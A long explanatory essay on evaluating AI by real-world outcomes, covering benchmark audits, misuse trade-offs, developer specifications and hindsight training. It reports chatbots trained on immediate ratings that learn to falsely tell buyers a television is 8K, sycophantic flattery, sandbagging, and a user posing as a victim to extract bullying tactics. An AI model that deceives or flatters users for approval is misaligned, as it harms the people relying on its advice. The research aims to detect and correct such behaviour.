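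To find out what existing tests measure, they had two outside coders examine 16 well-known benchmarks. The coders gave each benchmark 0, 1 or 2 on eight dimensions, according to whether it scored that aspect of a model's behaviour. These benchmarks received full marks:

| What the benchmark scores | Benchmarks with full marks |
|---|---|
| Clarifying an unclear request | Rifts |
| Letting the user steer how the model works | None |
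| Helping the user check the answer | None |
| Keeping track of earlier turns | MT-Bench, CURATe, τ-bench, Common Ground |
| Building a shared understanding | Rifts, Common Ground |
| Sharing the work of correcting mistakes | Common Ground |
| Adapting to a particular user | CURATe |
| Realistic rules and oversight | τ-bench |

τ-bench, which tests AI agents that must follow a company's policies, received a score of 1 for steering, and the other 15 benchmarks received 0. All 16 received 0 for helping users check answers. A benchmark might test whether a medical answer is right, but none tested whether the answer helped a patient check it.

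Using realistic data did not fix this problem. Chatbot Arena, where people chat with models and vote for the better one, received partial credit on four dimensions, and Arena-Hard, which uses prompts filtered from Chatbot Arena, received partial credit on one. WildBench draws on more than a million real conversations but scores a single response against a checklist.

Three of the eight dimensions (shared understanding, correcting mistakes and oversight) come from the team's own earlier research, which is a reason for caution. The main findings don't depend on them, because the dimensions for steering and checking come from other researchers. The way the team settled disagreements between coders is a more serious problem. It usually chose the lower score and called this conservative, but low scores support the claim that benchmarks measure too little. The coders disagreed on only eight of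 128 scores, so the effect is small. One of the eight matters for the main finding, because a coder had given HELM, a broad collection of tests, partial credit for helping users check answers.

The audit's result also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Weidinger and colleagues describe tests of how many of a model's statements can be traced to an identified source, and these tests might deserve partial credit. The audit shows a gap in some of the best-known benchmarks, but other tests may not share it.

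### One set of instructions, three models

In their 180-transcript test, mentioned earlier, Vishwarupe and colleagues examined whether a product's designers could fill the gap by giving the model better instructions. They wrote 15 medical, legal and technical requests, 12 of which left out important information, and put each to the three models under four sets of instructions. Coders who did not know which instructions the model had received scored how well each transcript would help a user check the answer. The averages for the 12 incomplete requests were:

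| Instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Clarify the request first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Propose a plan and wait for approval | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Help the user check the answer | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The last set of instructions required the model to state its uncertainty and assumptions and to give ways to verify the answer. With these instructions, Claude earned full marks on all 12 requests. GPT-4o's average did not change, and Llama's was lower than with no special instructions, though chance could explain Llama's differences.

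Twelve requests are too few to show that the instructions never help GPT-4o. In a separate example in the same paper, GPT-4o received similar instructions and answered a question about taking potassium with a blood pressure drug. It stated its confidence, listed its assumptions and suggested a blood test, and the answer earned full marks. The example was an illustration outside the blinded test, but it shows that the model can respond to such instructions.

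The experiment also had no human users. The coders graded text, so by the paper's own argument its results are weak evidence about deployment. Nobody knows whether patients who read Claude's suggestions would have checked anything. The large change in Claude's answers still supports the narrower conclusion that a company needs to test the model together with the instructions it will ship.

Vishwarupe and colleagues want anyone who calls a model aligned to report which instructions, tools and users their evidence covers, and to write "not measured" where they have no evidence. This would take little work, and a hospital could see if a vendor had never tested its product with patients.

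### What each method can show, and what it costs

Researchers who want to study outcomes directly have several methods to choose from:

| Method | What it can show | Costs and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| User trial with random assignment | Whether the model changed what people believe, decide or do | Slow and expensive, usually too small to detect rare harms |
| Simulated users | Faults that appear over a long conversation | Cheap, but simulations may not behave like people |
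| Field test | How people use a product for realistic tasks | Needs recruits and graders, and cannot show cause without a comparison group |
| Usage logs | What very many people ask for, over months or years | Cheap for the company, but raises privacy concerns and rarely shows what happens offline |
| Incident reports | Kinds of harm that nobody thought to test for | Cheap, but cannot show how common the harm is |
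| Staged release | Effects on a whole clinic, school or workplace | Exposes real people to the risk, and results may change at full scale |

Simulated users cost little, but the simulated patients in the UK medical study did much better than real people. Simulated users are therefore more useful for finding faults to investigate than for estimating how many people a fault will affect.

Usage logs can show an outcome when it happens on the same platform. Weidinger and colleagues cite research that found changes in people's skill and style after they learned the board game Go from an AI teacher. A company that runs a health chatbot usually has no record of whether a user later went to hospital. It could ask users, but those who reply may differ from those who don't.

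Incident reports don't show how common a problem is, because they leave out the total number of conversations. Forty reports of dangerous advice could mean 40 bad replies in a billion conversations, or thousands of bad replies that users mostly didn't notice or report. The reports are still valuable because a single well-documented case can reveal a fault that developers can then test for.

Staged release can provide a comparison group. Suppose a health service gives a chatbot to ten clinics in spring and makes another ten wait until autumn. Over the summer, emergency admissions per 1,000 patients fall from 50 to 46 at the clinics with the chatbot and from 52 to 50 at the others. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

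$$(46 - 50) - (50 - 52) = -2$$

The chatbot seems to have prevented two admissions per 1,000 patients, not four. This estimate assumes that admissions would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the chatbot, which is more plausible if the health service chose the early clinics at random.

Results from a small release can also be misleading when users compete with each other. If a few job applicants use AI to improve their applications, they may get more interviews. Once everyone does it, the advantage may disappear because employers still have the same number of jobs to offer.

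### Don't companies already measure outcomes?

Large companies constantly collect telemetry, automatic records of how people use a product. They also run A/B tests, which give different versions to randomly chosen groups of users. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that outside researchers can still add something, because measures such as clicks, retention and task completion show whether a product meets the deployer's goals, but not whether it helps users check what they read.

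Retention is a poor measure of benefit in some of the trials already described. People were more willing to return to a chatbot that flattered them, even though it made them less willing to repair a relationship. Task completion is often closer to what users want, since someone who asks for a refund and gets one has usually achieved their goal.

The reply is a good objection to these measures but not to telemetry or A/B testing. A company could randomly give half its users a new version and ask both halves two weeks later whether their problem had gone away. With millions of users, it could detect much smaller effects than most academic trials can. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept a version of this point and suggest standardising what companies already do. Weidinger and colleagues note that companies currently use such tests mostly to develop products and seldom publish tests of risk. Outsiders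 therefore can't tell whether a company has tested for harm and found none or hasn't tested at all.

### Harms that appear only after release

Rare harms are hard to detect for a simple statistical reason. If each conversation independently has a probability $p$ of causing serious harm, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ conversations is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

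$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a trial of 2,000 conversations finds no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 670, or 1,500 cases in a million conversations. Trials that look for a change in an already rare event, as the Kenyan trial did, need even more people.

To measure harms that develop slowly, studies need to follow many people over a long time. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) describe how people who get many good answers from a system may gradually stop checking them. The paper calls the gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should "calibration debt". Severe failures may be too rare to teach people to be careful again. This hypothesis is plausible, but it is drawn from earlier research, and the paper has no new data. An experiment lasting one afternoon could not test it.

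The model may also be out of date by the time a long study ends. The Kenyan trial published in 2026, for example, tested GPT-4o, an older model. Weidinger and colleagues connect this to Collingridge's dilemma, which is that evaluators know least about a technology when it is easiest to change. The dilemma is milder for AI because software is easier to change after release than a bridge or a drug, but an update cannot undo harm that has already happened.

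Effects on a whole society may not occur until much of it uses the technology. To measure them, researchers then need to compare places with different levels of access. One group did this to study ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Such comparisons become harder as access spreads, because fewer places remain without it. Forecasts can help before release, but Weidinger and colleagues point out that a forecast of which jobs AI can do doesn't show whether workers will become more productive or lose their jobs.

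### What output tests still do better

Tests of outputs are quick and cheap, and developers can repeat them every time a model changes. They also help locate faults. A developer who finds a wrong dose in a transcript knows what to fix, but if patients do badly in a trial, the cause might be the advice, the interface or a lack of transport.

For some dangers, waiting for the outcome would be unacceptable. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites Righetti's argument about tests of dangerous capabilities. If a model cannot answer the biology questions a weapon-maker would need to ask, it is probably safe in that respect. A model that can answer them is not necessarily dangerous, because a non-expert might still be unable to build a weapon. A model's failure to answer is reassuring only if the testers tried hard enough to get answers, since changing the prompts can change its score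 considerably.

Output tests become less informative when developers train a model to pass them. Weidinger and colleagues therefore recommend that independent evaluators keep some tests secret.

These tests are also good at covering rare situations. Few participants in an ordinary trial will have a sudden, severe headache, but a tester can send a model thousands of descriptions of one, including vague and incomplete ones. Estimating the total harm then requires combining several methods:

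$$P(\text{harm}) = P(s)\,\big[P(b \mid s)\,P(h \mid b, s) + P(g \mid s)\,P(h \mid g, s)\big]$$

Here $s$ means that a user describes an emergency, $b$ is a bad reply, $g$ is a good reply, and $h$ means that the user comes to harm because they do not get help in time. Evaluators can use logs to estimate how often such conversations occur, output tests to estimate how often the reply is bad, and user trials to estimate how often people fail to seek help after each kind of reply.

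Suppose that 200 of ten million conversations describe an emergency and 2 per cent of the replies to them are bad. If 30 per cent of users come to harm after a bad reply and 10 per cent after a good one, about one person would come to harm after a bad reply and about 20 after a good one. Making every reply good would prevent less than one case on average, while helping more people act on good advice could prevent many more. A developer who had only the output tests would see a 98 per cent success rate and might reasonably move on to another problem.

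## How should a model behave when it cannot know who is asking?

The estimate of harm from missed emergencies assumed that everyone who described an emergency wanted help. With other messages, the model receives the same words from people with very different purposes. An answer that benefits most of them may help a few hurt someone else.

### Is safety a property of the model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (Normal Tech, March 2024) that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge a model's safety without specifying the setting it is used in. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary note about a project deadline, while the harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees. To reliably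 refuse to write phishing emails, a model would therefore have to refuse to write ordinary emails too.

Even an explicit request for a phishing email can be innocent. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* mentions a security company that wants such emails to train a filter that would protect its customers. The same text would be harmful if a scammer used it.

Checking outputs for accuracy doesn't solve the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. Someone could ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories, which would all pass an accuracy check, and add the misleading context later.

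They make an exception for material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children, which they say models should refuse to produce. They originally included intimate images of adults made without consent, until a reader pointed out that a model can't know whether the person consented. In their correction, they still call a blanket refusal to create nude images a worthwhile trade-off, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

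That correction weakens the thesis a little. Even when a model lacks the context to tell good requests from bad ones, a rule inside it can be the best safeguard, depending on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Their argument is also mainly about misuse. They leave aside people who rely on flawed medical or legal advice, and accept that studying models makes sense in those cases. The argument therefore has little bearing on the man with the headache, who was harmed without anyone intending it.

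Critics of the essay replied that safety is sometimes a model property, because some safeguards work best in the model and others work best in the system or setting around it. This seems right, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that aligning models is not useless. What remains is a practical disagreement about where to put most of the effort. Each place gives a safeguard different information to work with:

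| Where the safeguard is | What it can take into account | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The conversation | Refuse, ask a question or leave out details |
| The developer's monitoring | An account's requests over weeks or months | Suspend the account |
| The deployer's product | Who its staff or customers are | Limit access to people it has checked |
| The point of attack | The link or attachment in the email | Block the email |

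Phishing favours the last row, since email scanners can examine the link. Monitoring is also easier than judging a single message, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account and sometimes at evidence of an actual attack. But it would be odd to leave the problem to an email scanner when a user states a harmful purpose in the first line, because the model then has enough information to judge the request.

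Safeguards around the model have limits too. Großmann cites a proof by Ball and colleagues that one can construct language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from benign ones. This is a worst case, so ordinary filters may still be useful, but it shows that moving a safeguard outside the model doesn't automatically give it the missing context.

Developers now use several layers of protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists model alignment, sandboxing (running the model in an isolated environment), safeguards that block some uses, and monitoring.

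### Can an answer help only the right people?

A very capable model might avoid the problem by finding advice that is useful to well-meaning people and useless to everyone else. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 5.5 in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*. The model refused to suggest ways of making a coworker unhappy, but it listed tactics and gave examples for a user who said they feared such treatment and wanted to know what to expect, which a bully could also say.

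They then described the uncertainty to the model and asked for an answer that would help only someone sincere. It replied that this was impossible, but that it could get close by writing from the target's point of view. Its suggestions included keeping brief notes and talking to a trusted colleague or manager.

Mattsson and colleagues used game theory to find out whether some trade-off is unavoidable. In their model, a defender and an attacker play a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Both know the payoffs but may not be able to work out their best strategies. An AI with unlimited computing power can work them out, but both players receive its advice.

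An invented game illustrates the argument. Each night a guard watches one of two doors and a burglar tries one. If the door he tries is unwatched, he takes goods worth 3 from door 1 or 1 from door 2. The guard's safest strategy is to choose at random each night, with a 3/4 chance of watching door 1. Her average loss is then 0.75 whichever door he tries.

Once the burglar knows her strategy, he can work out his own. If he tries door 1 with probability $q$, the guard loses $3q$ on average when she watches door 2 and $1-q$ when she watches door 1. His safest strategy makes these equal:

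$$3q = 1 - q \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

With two doors, the burglar could have found this without help. In a game with thousands of options, the hard part is finding out which ones matter, and the guard's strategy reveals them. The burglar then only has to solve a set of linear equations. Mattsson and colleagues prove that this works for almost all zero-sum games. If the advice always lets the defender find her best strategy, an attacker who is at least as good at computation can always find his. The AI therefore cannot fully help the defender while keeping anything important from the attacker, unless it can tell them apart.

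The result matters only where the attacker could not have found his strategy without help. It relies on the unproved belief, common among computer scientists, that finding such strategies is harder than solving linear equations.

Defenders who ask for advice still have some protection. A guard who follows her strategy loses at most 0.75 a night on average, whatever the burglar has read. His knowledge only removes her chance to do better against a burglar who makes mistakes. Outside the game, however, the victims of an attack have often never asked a model for anything, so its advice doesn't protect them.

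The theorem covers only complete help, so it leaves open whether an AI could avoid much of the harm by giving up a little helpfulness. To study this, Mattsson and colleagues built a second set of games in which the AI knows facts that the players don't. In one, treasure lies in one of two places and each player searches one. If only one player finds it, that player keeps it all, and otherwise they split it evenly. With no advice, the defender gets half on average. Telling her alone where the treasure is would raise this to three quarters, but telling both players would leave it at half, and no other public advice would help her either.

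In another game, selective announcements do help the defender. There are four equally likely situations. In two of them only the defender's choice affects the result, and in the other two only the attacker's does. A player who has the deciding choice and knows the situation will win. If the AI always announces the situation, the defender wins half the games, no better than with no AI. If it announces only the two situations that she can exploit, she wins all of those and half of the rest, or 75 per cent overall.

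The advice to keep notes and talk to a manager resembles this last case, because a target of bullying can use it and a bully mostly can't. How often such advice exists is an empirical question that can't be settled with the games. Someone who wants to learn chemistry or fix a security flaw may need the same facts as an attacker.

Developers can also try to find out who is asking. Mattsson and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Anthropic initially released some frontier models only to approved parties. A model could also ask follow-up questions that a real target could easily answer, such as what has already happened at work. But an attacker can invent an answer, or behave well for several conversations before asking for the valuable advice. These checks work only to the extent that the model can verify what people tell it, or that pretending takes more effort than the advice is worth.

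### Choosing one response for everyone who asks

A developer that can't identify individual users can still estimate what kinds of people send a message. A pharmacist decides about one customer at a time, but a model that receives the same words in the same setting will treat the senders much the same. A common approach is therefore to choose the response as a policy, by considering what would happen if everyone likely to send the message got that response.

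Suppose $N_b$ benign people each gain $b$ from an answer. $N_m$ malicious people also send the message, and the answer adds $\Delta p$ to each one's chance of causing a harm of size $H$. The expected value of answering, compared with refusing, is

$$V = N_b\, b - N_m\, \Delta p\, H$$

Suppose a million people ask a model the same question. Ten are malicious, and the answer raises each one's chance of a successful attack by 0.001. Each of the others gains 1 unit of benefit, for a total of 999,990. If a successful attack does 10 million units of harm, the expected loss is $10 \times 0.001 \times 10{,}000{,}000 = 100{,}000$, and the model should answer. If it does a billion, the expected loss is 10 million, and the model should refuse. Answering and refusing are equally good when the harm is about 100 million.

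Nearly everyone who asks is harmless in both cases, so "most people have a good reason to ask" can't settle the matter. The number of malicious people isn't enough either. Other guesses can reverse both verdicts:

| Malicious people in a million | Added chance of success | Harm if they succeed | Expected loss | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 10 million | 100,000 | Answer |
| 200 | 0.001 | 10 million | 2 million | Refuse |
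| 10 | 0.001 | 1 billion | 10 million | Refuse |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 1 billion | 500,000 | Answer |

Nobody knows these numbers precisely. Malicious users don't identify themselves, and serious attacks are too rare to measure how much an answer contributed. A best guess can also be misleading. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that ten of the million are malicious and a 10 per cent chance that a thousand are. The most likely number is ten, but the average is 109. With a harm of 10 million, the expected loss from answering is 1.09 million, and refusing is slightly better.

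The added chance of success, $\Delta p$, depends on what people could do without this answer, including by turning to another model. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend assessing this marginal risk separately for each kind of misuse. In 2024 they judged that releasing open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws, but substantial risk from intimate images made without consent. Such estimates go out of date as models improve. The Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents carried out a hack themselves, is a reason not to rely on the estimate for software flaws today.

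The estimate also depends on the setting. People who ask about dangerous drug doses are probably more trustworthy as a group on a system for hospital staff than on an anonymous website. Wording can also help distinguish benign from malicious people within a group. Suppose that in the first case above, 4 per cent of benign people and 60 per cent of malicious people use a particular phrase. Answering the people who use it would produce a gain of about 40,000 and an expected loss of 60,000, so refusing only them would raise the total value from about 900,000 to 920,000.

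That improvement lasts only until people learn which phrase to avoid. If all ten malicious people drop it, the rule makes the model refuse 40,000 harmless people and no malicious ones. Avoiding the phrase can be easy. In the coworker example, the bully only had to write as the victim.

The calculation also has a moral weakness. It adds up small benefits to a million people and weighs the total against a grave harm to someone who never agreed to the risk. People accept this trade-off for kitchen knives and road maps, which also help a few criminals, but they may reasonably be less willing to accept it when the harm is irreversible and the benefit is slight.

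Choosing a policy this way means judging it by its expected outcomes, so one recipient's misuse would not show that the policy was wrong. Finding 200 malicious accounts when the developer had assumed there were ten might show that it was.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

So far the choice has been between answering and refusing. Suppose there is also a partial answer that gives each benign user 0.8 instead of 1 and adds only 0.00002 to each malicious user's chance of success:

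| Response | Expected value if the harm is 10 million | Expected value if the harm is 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | +899,990 | −9,000,010 |
| Partial answer | +797,992 | +599,992 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The partial answer is much better than either alternative when the harm is a billion, but when the harm is 10 million, leaving out details wastes about 100,000.

OpenAI adopted a method built on this idea in August 2025 and called it safe completions. Earlier safety training had taught models to classify the request and then either comply fully or refuse. This worked for openly malicious requests. It worked less well for dual-use questions, which have both harmless and harmful uses, because an innocent wording could unlock the full answer. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI's researchers describe training that scores the model's output instead. An answer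 earns a reward for being helpful only so far as it stays within the safety policy:

$$r = h \times s$$

Here $h$ is a score for helpfulness and $s$ a score for safety, each between 0 and 1. For illustration, a detailed answer that seriously breaks the policy might have $h = 1$ and $s = 0$ and so earn nothing, while a safe general explanation with $h = 0.7$ and $s = 1$ would earn 0.7. A refusal can also earn something if it includes an explanation and a safe alternative. The model therefore no longer has to decide whether a user is honest before it can say anything useful.

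OpenAI used safe completions in GPT-5 and compared that model with o3, an earlier one trained to refuse. It also ran a controlled experiment on models that differed in their safety training. Safe completions made answers safer, especially to dual-use questions, and considerably more helpful. The remaining failures were less severe.

These tests graded text and did not measure whether people with bad intentions achieved less, which would be very hard to test ethically. The method therefore targets outputs, though the policy behind $s$ relies on a prediction about which details would help someone do harm. If that prediction is wrong, a model can earn the full reward for a harmful answer.

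Safe completions are still subject to the trade-off that Mattsson and colleagues proved, because they give up some helpfulness. Mattsson and colleagues discuss imperfect advice as one way to handle it, but warn that limiting advice too much could resemble sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. A security engineer who receives a vague answer may also assume the model can't provide more detail. The model can reduce this problem by indicating when it has left something out.

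### What developers' published documents ask for

Three large developers have published accounts of how their models should behave. All three ask models to consider more than the literal request, but they differ in how much they leave to the model's judgement.

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, as reorganised in October 2026, models should use good judgement in situations that instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America, the spec's harm minimisation value combines attention to foreseeable consequences with firm safety boundaries. A model is therefore not meant to cross a boundary because it predicts good results. The revision adds guidance on how models should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to infer what people intend. That context might help a model distinguish an engineer from an attacker, but the company has to keep and use more personal information to provide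 it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on how far the model should go in predicting what is good for someone. If a user may later regret sending an angry email, the model can point this out and help them reflect. It should weigh the effects on the user but leave the choice to them, and not treat its forecast of their eventual decision as a decision already made.

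Under the new version, GPT should also treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when a task looks like a test or simulation, unless it has explicit instructions otherwise. But Mowshowitz notes that users can now override the principle of controlling and communicating side effects. He regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference because users already had much of this power.

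Anthropic relies more on explanation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, reports that the company moved from training Claude on a simple list of principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response, to teaching it why it should act in certain ways. In its constitution, Anthropic likewise generally prefers judgement to rigid rules. Mowshowitz contrasts the principles and rules of action in OpenAI's document with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the difference may have grown.

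In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for AI models. The 37-page draft centres on human control and is intended to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It bans certain actions, and Microsoft has asked for feedback on its principles (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Such a model would accept a worse result in a particular case, even if it could correctly foresee that breaking the rule would do more good.

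Labels such as "rules" and "character" somewhat exaggerate the differences. OpenAI's document directs models to follow the spirit as well as the letter of instructions, and OpenAI says it combines background values with explicit rules that people can read and check. The differences matter most when a model's forecast conflicts with an instruction. Microsoft's draft requires the model to follow the rule, while Anthropic's constitution gives it more room to consider the rule's purpose.

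### Rules or judgement?

Outsiders can check whether a model followed a rule more easily than whether it used good judgement. If a rule forbids a kind of content, a tester can read a transcript and see whether the model complied. If the model is supposed to weigh the consequences, the tester needs to know what the model could have foreseen and how much each possible effect should count, and two careful testers may disagree. With rules, users and deployers also know what to expect, which helps a hospital that has to plan around a model's refusals.

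Rules also have the advantage of commitment. Mattsson and colleagues describe a game in which a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the AI knows which and can prove it to the attacker. Without an AI, the attacker doesn't know which defender he faces and chooses a minor attack, which leaves the defender with a payoff of 2. An AI that judges each case separately will announce that a strong defender is strong, because the attacker then stays away and the defender gets 3. The attacker soon realises that silence means weakness and launches a major attack whenever the AI is silent, which leaves the weak defender with −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5, even though the AI does its best for the defender in each case.

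A binding rule never to discuss a defender's strength would restore the original result. A chatbot could create the same problem if it reassured people whenever a security system was sound and declined to comment when it wasn't, because attackers would learn from its refusals which systems were weak. Judging each message well can therefore still produce a bad policy, and a rule can avoid this because it covers all the cases at once.

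Rules can fail in situations that their authors did not foresee. A model with good judgement could notice that a headache came on suddenly, instead of recommending a doctor for every symptom. Rules can also be easy to get round. If a model refuses a request only when the user states a bad purpose, the user will leave it out.

Judgement gives people something to argue with. A user can claim to be a nurse, describe an invented emergency or explain at length why the usual risk doesn't apply. Suppose a model that uses judgement answers half of the benign people in the earlier example but also lets malicious people talk it round 10 per cent of the time. Compared with a rule to refuse everyone, this gives the following results:

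| | Harm of 10 million | Harm of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to benign users | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Expected loss from malicious users | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Better choice | Judgement | Refuse everyone |

The model makes the same mistakes in both columns. In the second, using judgement is worthwhile if the model answers benign users at more than ten times the rate it answers malicious ones, but the ratio is only five. This is a good reason to use firm rules for the most serious harms and judgement for the rest. It also explains why a persuasive argument for crossing such a rule should make a model more suspicious. Malicious users have more reason to prepare one, so they probably make up a larger share of the people who present one than of users overall.

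The choice of rules still depends on forecasts, but the developer can make them in advance. It can study logs, consult specialists and revise its estimates, none of which a model can do in the middle of a conversation with a stranger. If the developer publishes its assumptions with the rule, outsiders can challenge them, although precise estimates of misuse might help attackers.

A document that relies on judgement has to show how to judge cases where considerations conflict. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document don't do this, because several reasons support the same answer. If the user is honest, the request is legal and the information is harmless, a model can't learn from the example which of these mattered. More useful examples would change one fact at a time, such as the size of the harm or whether the user is on a hospital's system, and show when the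 answer should change.

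## Can a model be trained on outcomes directly?

A written specification can require a model to weigh the consequences of its answers, but training also has to reward the model for doing so. Under RLHF, the reward reflects the opinions of raters who have usually seen only the conversation. They may prefer an answer because it is correct, but also because it is confident, reassuring or flattering. In the sycophancy experiments, people gave higher ratings to answers that made them less willing to repair a relationship. One remedy is to find out how things turned out for the user and base the reward on that.

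### Rating advice after seeing where it led

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. They point out that anyone who rates advice at the end of a conversation is predicting how it will turn out. Whether a chatbot's shopping advice helped depends on what the customer buys and whether it does what they need, but the rating comes before the purchase. The rater's prediction depends on what the chatbot has just said, so ordinary training can reward a chatbot for raising false hopes.

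The paper separates two ways of valuing a conversation. In simplified form, they are

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \sum_s b(s)\,U(s,a) \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \sum_s P(s)\,U(s,a)$$

Here $s$ is a possible state of the world, such as a television having or lacking some feature, $a$ is what the person does after the conversation, and $U$ is how well that turns out for them. The foresight value uses $b$, the person's beliefs when the conversation ends, while the hindsight value uses $P$, the probabilities from a separate model of the world. The chatbot can change $b$ by what it writes, but not $P$. It can still raise the hindsight value by helping the person choose a better $a$, as good advice should.

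In one of their examples, a buyer needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on offer has it. Only the chatbot can see the specifications. Buying nothing has a utility of 0, and buying a television without the required feature has a utility of −1. For a suitable purchase, the utility is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the maximum is 1. If a false assurance leaves the buyer 95 per cent sure that the cheapest television is 8K, the buyer expects a utility of $0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-1) = 0.9$ from buying it.

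| What the chatbot says | What the buyer does | Utility the buyer expects | Actual utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cheapest television is 8K | Buys it | 0.9 | −1 |
| None of them is 8K | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

A buyer who rates the conversation as soon as it ends will probably prefer the lie, but would prefer the truth after the television arrives.

Liang and colleagues simulate the outcome, because waiting for real customers to make bad purchases would be slow and waiting for medical advice to cause harm would be unethical. A language model plays the customer, reads the chatbot's answer and picks one of the products or none. An evaluator chooses between two conversations only after the simulation shows whether the purchase met the customer's needs. The predicted outcome may be wrong, but it doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot can't bias it in its own favour by exaggerating.

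Hindsight simulation therefore trains the chatbot on expected outcomes. The reward is based on a forecast of what the answer will lead to, and the person whose approval the chatbot is trained to win no longer makes that forecast.

### What hindsight training achieved

The researchers trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as the evaluator and simulated the outcomes. When they trained Llama-2-7B on immediate ratings of its shopping advice, simulated satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility fell to −0.71. When they trained it with simulated outcomes instead, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but utility was higher, at 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own, less accurate model simulated the outcomes, which supports the claim that independence matters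 more than precision.

They then had 200 people shop with the help of Llama-3-8B. Half used a version trained on immediate ratings, and half used a version trained on hindsight ratings. Participants received a requirement, asked about the products and decided whether to buy. They rated the chatbot twice. Between the two ratings, buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, and they could then return it.

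| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, measured by returns | 64% | 23% |

A company that surveyed customers at the end of the chat would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots.

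The effects also spread beyond shopping. On a test of whether models can recognise made-up answers, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 57 to 50 per cent after training on immediate ratings of shopping advice. With hindsight training instead, it was 58 per cent.

These are good results on an easy case. Whether a purchase succeeded depended on one stated requirement, the facts were in a table, and participants chose from questions with prepared replies. They also didn't have to live with the television they chose. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

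Their own mathematics shows how much a short simulation can miss. They use a discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1 that makes each later step count for less. If the simulation stops after $N$ steps, the share of the possible difference in value that lies beyond it is at most

$$\gamma^{N+1}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, this is 90 per cent with no simulation, 31 per cent after 10 steps and 0.5 per cent after 50. A television's faults show up early, but the faults in advice to leave a job may take longer to appear, and simulating the next five years would involve a lot of guesswork.

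Relying on simulated people is a further weakness. In the UK medical study, language models playing patients did much better than real participants. A simulated reader would probably notice the last item in the chatbot's list of headache causes and call an ambulance, so training would fully reward the reply that misled the man at home. Training could correct the fault only if the simulated readers made the same mistakes as real readers.

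### Learning from what real users write next

A developer could avoid simulated users by training on real conversations. In Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, the hindsight comes from the user's next message. Suppose someone asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. The researchers show the model the complaint and recalculate how likely it would have been to write each word of its original answer. For each word $y_i$, the training signal is

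$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model gives the word, $x$ is the conversation up to that point, $y_{<i}$ is the answer so far and $o$ is the user's next message. If a complaint in $o$ lowers a word's probability from 0.4 to 0.1, the signal is about −1.4, and training makes the word less likely next time, without anyone having to label the answer.

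They trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations. Qwen3-8B improved modestly on every benchmark they report. Its score for following instructions, for example, rose from 83.9 to 85.0. Qwen3-4B improved on two of the five tests, barely changed on two others and got slightly worse at difficult maths and coding questions.

A user's next message reflects only what the user has noticed. It is useful for correcting a wrong format or code that crashes, but the buyer who has just heard that a television is 8K will probably write "thanks". Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises the user's hidden measure of how good a response is. This result is reassuring only when the user can judge the response.

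### An opt-in mode for long-term well-being

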